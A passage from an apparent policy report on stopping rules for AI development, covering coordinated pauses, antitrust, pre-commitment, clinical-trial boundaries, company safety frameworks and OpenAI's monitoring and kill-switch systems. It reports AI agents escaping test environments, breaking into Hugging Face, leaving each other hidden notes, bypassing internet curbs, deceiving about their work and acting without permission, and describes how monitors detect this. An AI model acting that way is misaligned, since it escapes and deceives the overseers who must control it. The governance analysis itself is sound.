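OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits this more hopeful reading, because no similar revolt followed and some staff had wanted more caution. But Altman supported that pause, and nobody has yet seen a board halt an important model against the wishes of the chief executive, the staff and the investors. The events of 2023 suggest that directors who try will need a clear public reason and the support of key employees before they act.

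### Pausing together

If the main obstacle to stopping is the fear of stopping alone, developers could agree in advance to stop together. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this called coordinated pausing. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

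The open letter of March 2023 called for all laboratories to pause for six months, and none of them did. Schuett explained in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) that a coordinated pause would instead begin only after a failed test and last as long as the problem did. It might also happen many times.

A false alarm would cost more under this scheme because it would stop several companies at once. If it stopped three similar runs, it would cost $1.5 billion, and the threshold in the example would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. A 0.9% chance of danger would still justify the pause, and none of the three companies would lose ground to the others. But the alarm would be weaker evidence about the other two models, so their developers might reasonably test them first and resume sooner.

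Such a scheme needs reliable tests, and in 2023 Schuett considered the lack of them the main obstacle. It also needs a way to check that everyone has stopped. The New Indian Express compares this problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks just like one that is answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference if the company let them in.

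Competitors who agree to pause may be breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. These include agreements among competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence.

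The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. The risk is intermediate if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The features that make a joint pause dependable, such as binding promises and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

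No court has ruled on such a scheme, and judges might treat a catastrophic risk differently from ordinary competition. Fear of a lawsuit may still deter the companies, since a company that loses can owe three times the damage. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that Congress could protect temporary pauses tied to a specific danger, or that regulators could publish guidance on what they would allow. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies could use a broad exemption to delay products or keep out competitors. A narrow exemption that required a failed test, an outside auditor and an end date would be harder to abuse.

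A law that required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. In the meantime, a developer can lawfully pause on its own and publish the evidence behind its decision, leaving its rivals to decide for themselves.

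## Rules fixed before the alarm

A developer that intends to shut down a dangerous model may change its mind when the alarm comes, because by then it has waiting customers, money already spent and close competitors. A pre-committed rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to what action, can help guard against this, but whoever writes the rule can usually rewrite it.

### Why people bind themselves

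In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might give up a choice. Ulysses can predict when his judgement will fail, so he acts while he can still think clearly. His plan works only because the crew can hold him and cannot hear the song. An AI company that fixes a shutdown rule in advance likewise needs someone who can enforce it and is not under the same pressure to drop it.

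A binding rule can help even someone whose judgement never fails. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes worth the expense, and the government builds the dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem.

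An AI developer could face the same problem with its own staff. Suppose a company announces that it will not release a new model without safeguards, which would cost $50 million to prepare. If the safeguards are not ready, delaying the release would cost the company $300 million, while releasing the model anyway would cost it $100 million on average. Staff who expect the company to give way will work on something else, and the company will then release the model without safeguards because delay would cost more. If staff believe the rule, they will prepare the safeguards, and the company will release the model without delay and lose $50 million instead of $100 million.

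### The toxin puzzle

Resolving to obey a rule may not be enough. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives before you have to drink, and you may change your mind without losing it. You already know that you will have no reason to drink once you have been paid, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do.

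A promise to pause can have the same structure. The developer wins trust and attracts recruits when it makes the promise, and keeps most of those gains whether or not it later pauses. If the promise will be the only reason to pause when the time comes, the developer's leaders may be unable to sincerely intend to keep it.

The philosopher David Gauthier replied that drinking the toxin can be rational if the whole plan, including the drinking, leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Critics answer that he is still recommending a day of pointless illness. A better reply is that a pause, unlike drinking the toxin, may prevent a disaster, so the developer will often have a good reason to go through with it. The puzzle matters most when carrying on serves the developer's interests but not society's.

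In that case the developer can give itself a reason to keep its promise. Kavka's billionaire forbids side bets, but a company can sign a contract that makes breaking the promise expensive. In the earlier example, a penalty of slightly more than $320 million, if it were certain to be enforced, would give the owners a reason to stop, so they could also intend to stop.

### The parts of a usable rule

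A rule needs six parts to work under pressure. The example below is invented.

| Part | Example for an agent in training | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Network records show that the agent has reached a computer outside its test environment | Staff debate whether the event is serious enough |
| Action | Suspend every job that uses the same weights, and keep the weights and records | Staff end one task while other copies carry on |
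| Deadline | Within 15 minutes of the alert | The agent keeps working during a long investigation |
| Named decider | The safety engineer on duty, or a named deputy | Each person assumes that someone else will act |
| Conditions for restarting | Engineers have closed the route, and a separate team has tried and failed to reopen it | The pause ends when people lose patience, or never ends |
| Cost for breaking the rule | The company must publish its reasons within a week and pay a fixed penalty | Staff treat the rule as advice |

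This trigger would have stopped OpenAI's agents in late May 2026, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff would not have had to decide first whether a faulty setting was to blame. The condition for restarting might have mattered even more, because OpenAI closed one route in July and resumed the tests two days later. The rule would also cause some needless stops, since faulty settings sometimes let harmless agents onto the internet.

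Precise rules make small breaches visible, but they don't prevent a company from relaxing the rules afterwards. Anthropic's first safety framework required tests at least every three months. In a 2024 review, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted finishing one round three days late. Nobody could have identified this lapse if the company had promised only to test its models regularly. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

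### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has some of the best-developed stopping rules. While a trial compares a new drug with a placebo, patients in one group may be dying needlessly, so an independent monitoring board examines the results at intervals. Each look increases the risk of a false positive. If the drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of producing one. With five equally spaced looks at that level, the chance of at least one rises to about 14%.

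In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that keep the overall chance at 5%. At each look, the statisticians calculate z, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of chance variation in that difference. With five looks, the boundary at look number k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k),

in either direction. The table applies it to an invented trial in which about 20% of patients die. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug has no effect.

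| Look | Patients in each group | z needed | p-value | Difference in death rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 25.8 percentage points |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 5.2 |

At every look in this trial, the boundary is a difference of about 26 deaths between the two groups. That difference would be very strong evidence of a real effect among the first 200 patients but only moderate evidence among 1,000. The rule is strict early because early results vary widely by chance, and a trial that stops early learns less about side effects and long-term benefits. Early strictness also keeps the final boundary close to 1.96, the value for a single test, so the trial loses little of its ability to detect a real effect. An alternative method by Stuart Pocock uses 2.41 at all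 five looks, which makes it easier to stop early and harder to reach a positive result at the end.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested whether the drug propranolol reduced deaths among heart-attack survivors, planned seven looks at the data with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for stopping early. At several early looks, z passed 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the trial continued because the boundaries were higher. At the sixth look, in October 1981, z reached 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended nine months early.

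The board may continue the trial after the results cross the boundary, for instance if important data are missing or patients need longer follow-up. It may also stop the trial before the results cross the boundary because of an unexpected side effect or new results from another trial. Many boards accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The boundary is still useful because a board that departs from it has to explain why.

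### How far this fits AI

Unlike a clinical trial, an AI training run has no control group. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how much a control group matters. Doctors had widely prescribed drugs to steady the heartbeat after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. In 1989 the trial stopped giving patients two of these drugs after 56 of the 730 patients on them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed those deaths on heart disease.

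AI developers have some partial substitutes. They can give an old and a new model the same test, run one model with and without safeguards, or compare a training run's alerts with those from earlier runs. They could also release a new model to a random half of users at first. That might reveal a common harm, such as bad medical advice, but a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 runs would almost certainly not show up in time.

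Each new patient in a drug trial tests the same drug, but an AI model changes as it trains, so a month of good behaviour may be weak evidence of how it will behave after another month of training. The model may also learn to recognise the tests.

The main reason clinical trials set strict boundaries for stopping early doesn't carry over to AI. Doctors can rarely restart a trial that has announced a benefit, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients the placebo, but a developer can usually resume a paused run. An AI rule might still require less evidence for stopping at later looks, because a more capable model can do more harm.

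Developers can still decide, before seeing the data, when to look at it and what would count as a bad result. They should also account for the number of tests they run, because twenty independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. They should require stronger evidence from each test if a failure would cancel the model, but they don't need to if it would lead only to a half-hour pause.

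### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

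OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had promised to but had not.

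The approach had some success. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers it used when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the invented example of the $50 million safeguards, the threat of delay was likewise supposed to get the work done in time.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

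### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

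Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that it could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, said it was "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. The company also argued that its rivals would continue if it stopped.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the commitment was a mistake from the start because nobody knew enough in 2023 to specify when a pause would be right. A rigid rule could therefore force a very expensive pause that did little for safety. The rule also gave staff a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could bring the company to a halt. He accepts that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone, but thinks this would depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing, which are hard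 to write into a rule. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, because staff will work towards them.

Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the commitment as firm and benefited from the trust this brought. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. If people cannot rely on such promises, rival laboratories and governments will find it harder to make agreements later. The new policy also goes further than the old exception, because Anthropic may now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold without the safeguards it recommends.

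The two sides also agree on some points. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company responsible for breaking its word. thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break a commitment. Williams and Freund, who were critical at first, also came to prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept. They still think Anthropic could have made more binding promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

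Karnofsky and the critics describe two different failures, and there is evidence of both. Anthropic learned from experience that its tests were ambiguous, which supports the view that the rule was badly designed. But competition and slow governments were foreseeable in 2023, and relaxing the rule because of them is an example of time inconsistency. The timing also supports the critics' view. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The third version replaced that threshold with a higher one. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as a precaution, without waiting for the model to cross the old threshold.

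A developer could make a rule harder to abandon at the last moment by limiting when changes take effect. For example, a change that weakens a rule might apply only to models whose training begins at least six months later. The company could still correct mistakes in its rules, but it couldn't use the change to exempt a model it was already preparing to release.

### What the policy says now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists two sets of safeguards for each danger threshold. One is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

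Two kinds of publication partly replace the old commitment. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it believes the benefits justify them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system at least as good as outside testers at finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026.

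Anthropic would have crossed its threshold for automating AI research if, for example, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would not then have to stop development, but it would have to pursue better security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish a report with outside review.

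An April revision of the policy made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. In November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No trigger in the policy's published text required the pause, so the pause is evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act without a binding rule.

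The pause is only modest evidence, because it applied to releases and not to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted to slow it down and proposed legal speed limits. It is also unclear whether the pause was a sacrifice, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. In April, thezvi had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. By early December it was too soon to say whether this pause qualified.

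### What other companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which was a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on that criterion, at 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level but did not mention withdrawing models already in use. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down.

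Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical danger thresholds. Most did better at describing how they would decide whether to proceed. The policies therefore often lack a trigger, the part staff most need in an emergency. These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they would do, and they cover Anthropic's earlier policy, before it removed the commitment to pause.

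Companies can also remove a trigger once it becomes inconvenient. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published the final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that Grok 4's results led xAI to remove them, but outsiders cannot rule this out because xAI gave no reasons for the change.

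Some of these promises are now legally enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is far less than the $0.5 billion cost of a needless stop in the running example, so the fine alone would rarely change a decision. The fine may also encourage developers to promise less, since they can't violate commitments they haven't made. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would reduce that incentive.

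### Researchers' views on red lines

A red line is a limit that should bring a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies, universities and elsewhere about red lines for AI that automates AI research. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea.

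A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are cruder than expert oversight, but everyone can see what they require.

Others doubted that anyone could draw the line in the right place. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. A test score is easy to measure, for example, but a model might pass the test without being able to improve itself. Interviewees also expected verification to be difficult, and some thought enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. One worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and that one drawn too late wouldn't help when people needed it.

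Almost all of them supported greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and which models they were using internally. These reports would give everyone better evidence, but would not settle who must act on a worrying report, or when. A red line could fill that gap. If it required only a small step, such as a short pause and an outside review, a badly placed line would do limited damage.

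The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the events of 2026, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues do not present the sample as representative of the field. The interviews are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of how opinion is divided.

### Rules and judgement

Rules fail when nobody has foreseen the situation. Most frameworks list familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for new ones. Few people writing a framework in 2025 would have thought to list agents leaving each other notes on a download service. A rule can still work in an unforeseen situation if its trigger is a broken safeguard, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, because staff can recognise this without knowing what the agent will do next. People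 can also keep following a rule after it stops making sense, as American officers did with their checklists in June 1980.

People can use judgement to handle surprises, but their judgement is least reliable when stopping is expensive and they have something to lose. In the running example, even if staff correctly clear 80% of false alarms, letting them override the rule is worthwhile only if they wrongly clear fewer than about 9% of true alarms. If pressure to finish the run raises that share to 20%, the company should not let them override the rule.

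It should probably be easier to stop an AI system than to keep it running after an alarm. Staff should be free to stop a system even when no rule requires it, since a short pause does little harm and they may have noticed something the people who wrote the rules did not. Letting a system run after a trigger should require written evidence that the alarm is false. Clinical monitoring boards have more freedom than this, but they have a control group to guide them and rarely have a financial stake in the result. OpenAI adopted a version of this stricter approach in 2026, when it gave staff thirty minutes to show that a severe alert was false before they had to pause the activity.

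## Who may stop the system, and what happens if doubt remains

OpenAI's thirty-minute limit is a default to stop, a rule that requires the operator to halt a system unless someone shows by a deadline that the alarm is false. Under the more usual rule, the system keeps running unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The two rules lead to different actions only when the deadline arrives and staff still do not know whether the system is dangerous.

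In the running example, a million training runs produce 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are true. If investigators clear 80% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, about 2,090 runs are still in doubt at the deadline. Averaged over all million runs, stopping those in doubt costs about $1 million per run, because some 2,000 of the stops are needless, while letting them continue costs about $45 million per run, because 90 of them are dangerous. Stopping is therefore a much better default here, even though about 96% of the stops are needless.

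A default to stop moves the burden of proof from the people who are worried to the people who want to continue. Before the Challenger launch, such a rule would have required the managers to prove that the shuttle was safe to launch, which would have been very hard in the cold weather.

The rule does not remove the pressure, though, because it gives staff who want a run to finish a reason to declare the alarm false just before the deadline. Someone outside the project should therefore decide whether the alarm is false. The rule also works badly if there are more alarms than people can check. The operator must then halt a lot of harmless work or, more probably, make the monitor less sensitive.

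### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI announced its rule on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was preliminary evidence about Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which it describes as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

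Without waiting for proof, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it.

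During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, engineers strengthened the isolation of the company's research systems, tested them by attacking them, and extended the monitoring.

Under the new rule, detectors examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes after a concern arises. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine" within another thirty minutes that the alert is false.

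An hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, which may be too long if a model is already attacking other computers. But the rule is broad. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

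The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing that is, so outsiders cannot work out the full cost. In the running example, the monitor reduces the average loss from $50 million to $10 million per run, so it is worth up to $40 million per run. A 20% surcharge would therefore pay for itself as long as the monitored computing cost less than $200 million per run. A developer whose agents had just broken into another company would have reason to assume a base rate far above one in 10,000, which would make the monitor worth much more.

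### The rule under test

On September 20, a model in training reached an outside service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert within about 18 minutes, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

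If this was a top-priority alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The monitor had worked and the reviewer had been quick. Staff may have assumed the run was allowed to continue because it was still going, an easy mistake when people are used to a machine stopping runs. Under a default to stop, their confusion should have been enough reason to end the run.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones but treated it as important because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security. The company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and other runs depended on the same assumption. OpenAI therefore paused all training,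 evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The training pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The guidelines that OpenAI published on September 29 go further than the thirty-minute rule. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend a priority alert that calls a person and automatically pauses the run, so that staff investigate after it has stopped. This removes the half hour in which a dangerous model could do harm. It also causes more needless pauses, but that is a good trade when a pause causes little disruption.

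Control Room, the 35-second halt system that OpenAI introduced in November, applies the same idea. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system itself goes down. Raj reports that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case. A fault in Control Room could now halt research across the company, but OpenAI evidently prefers that risk to being unable to stop the research.

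A faster switch would have helped little in September if nobody had been sure whether to use it. Control Room reduces that problem because a monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person. It is unknown whether the monitors trigger too many stops or too few. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

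### Who should hold the power

Some industries let any worker stop work, a power known as stop-work authority. US rules for offshore drilling, for example, give it to everyone on a platform who sees an imminent danger. The person closest to a problem often notices it first, and an accident may happen while they look for a manager.

Workers who have the power to stop work often fail to use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it on April 20, 2010, when a pressure test on the well gave alarming readings. They accepted a harmless explanation and carried on, and the blowout that evening killed eleven people. Pilots are similarly required to abandon a landing if their approach is not stable by a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the landings they continue end safely, so pilots learn that they can usually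 ignore the rule. Abandoning a landing also has dangers.

Toyota's factories have had more success with stop-work authority. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The assembly line stops by default unless they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, which gives them about a minute. Workers pull the cord routinely, and nobody treats a stop as an extraordinary event. An AI developer might get more use out of stop-work authority if the first step were as small as calling for help.

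If any employee can stop the system, one careless or hostile person could halt work that costs millions of dollars a day. Limiting each employee to a short pause, after which others must decide whether to extend it, would prevent most of that harm.

A safety team can judge the evidence better than most employees, and it need not have a stake in the product. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject them. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

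Such advice can be effective without a veto. At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised by its researchers. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the predecessor was less than a month old, and Altman described the decision as normal business because users would not have liked the model. It would be a harder test if the safety team objected to a model that customers wanted.

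Giving the safety team a veto would settle that case, but it might cause needless stops. People whose job is to prevent disasters are blamed when they miss one but bear little of the loss from a delay. Their threshold for stopping the system could be too low for the same reason that an owner's is too high.

Directors can overrule both the safety team and the chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. A board is well placed to decide about a release, which can wait for a meeting, but it can hardly convene within thirty minutes. It also gets most of its information from the executives it is supposed to check. Power over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since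 OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. Staff and investors can also undo a board's decision, as they did in November 2023.

An outside evaluator is more credible to the public because it has no product to sell, but the developer usually decides what it may see and whether to invite it back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies commonly include external oversight as a way to encourage the companies to carry out the policy, which is much weaker than a power to stop the system. A contract could let an evaluator order a short pause and guarantee its fee for several years, so that it would not lose work by using that power.

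Only a government can stop a company that refuses to stop, or stop its rivals at the same time. Pachocki, the chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in September that the company would withhold further scaling on its own as needed, but that broader interventions were required. A regulator can also consider harm to the public that a company's owners would leave out of their decision.

However, regulators may lack the knowledge or the will to act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second crashed the following March. In June 2026 the US government made the opposite choice with Fable 5, acting three days after its release because someone had demonstrated a way around the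 safeguards. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Perez notes that Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

US mining law offers a useful pattern. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission. The government can therefore act on incomplete evidence, but has to defend its decision if challenged.

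Courts hear both sides and publish their reasons. In 1986, the American judge Richard Posner proposed a version of the stopping threshold for them. Under his formula, a court should grant an injunction before trial if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's probability of winning, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from refusing the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from granting it. Courts can also make the plaintiff put up money to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves wrong.

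In a 2008 case about whales and naval sonar, the US Supreme Court set a stricter test, under which a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 0.9% chance of a catastrophe would probably fail that test, however large the catastrophe. Someone also has to bring the case, and people outside a laboratory rarely know what is happening inside it. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing a long stop than to ordering an urgent one.

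Who should have the power to stop an AI system depends on how disruptive the stop would be. A monitor or any employee should be able to pause a job for a few hours, because speed matters most and a mistaken pause does little harm. A safety team could reasonably extend the pause for days. Only senior leaders or a regulator should withdraw a model that many people rely on, because they can be held accountable for the result.

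### Protecting people who stop a system needlessly

In the running example, there are 111 false alarms for every true one. Suppose an engineer who stops a run loses a bonus if the alarm proves false. The reward for a correct stop would then have to be 111 times the lost bonus to make stopping worthwhile for the engineer, so it is simpler to remove the penalty.

A fair rule would judge people on what they knew at the time. If they honestly and reasonably believed there was a danger, a needless stop should not affect their pay or promotion. The company would bear the loss, as it does with other costs of running a dangerous process safely. People who stop a system out of malice, or without looking at the evidence they had, would get no protection. Petrov's reprimand shows that the protection should also cover someone who disbelieves an alarm, provided the rules left the decision to their judgement.

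The law gives only partial help. In 1974 two workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, because a colleague had fallen through it and died less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to seek help another way, even if the fear turns out to be wrong.

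That regulation concerns dangers to the workers themselves, so an engineer who halts a training run to protect strangers would probably fall outside it. Whistleblower laws only partly fill this gap, because they generally protect people who report a danger and have few provisions for people who stop one. The offshore drilling rules come closer, since they require companies to let workers stop a job without fear of reprisal. Until AI law contains something similar, employees depend on their company's written promises.

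### How often anyone stops harmful AI

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. The study started with about 1,400 reported incidents and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident, using a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system.

In cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the study found that legal or institutional authority was mostly what was missing for harms to information, the economy or society. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means. A law that lets a regulator halt a harmful agent would therefore achieve little if nobody had built a way to halt it, and a better switch would do little about a system spreading false information if nobody had the right to use it.

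The study covers far more cases than a person could easily read, but its figures depend on the language models' judgement. Two models that each labelled incidents "no stop" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of them, so even fairly high agreement can mean little. Models from different laboratories are also trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. It is fairly simple to tell whether anyone stopped a system if the report mentions it, but news reports often describe the harm and leave out what the operator did next. Judging what would have made a stop possible is harder because it concerns something that never happened.

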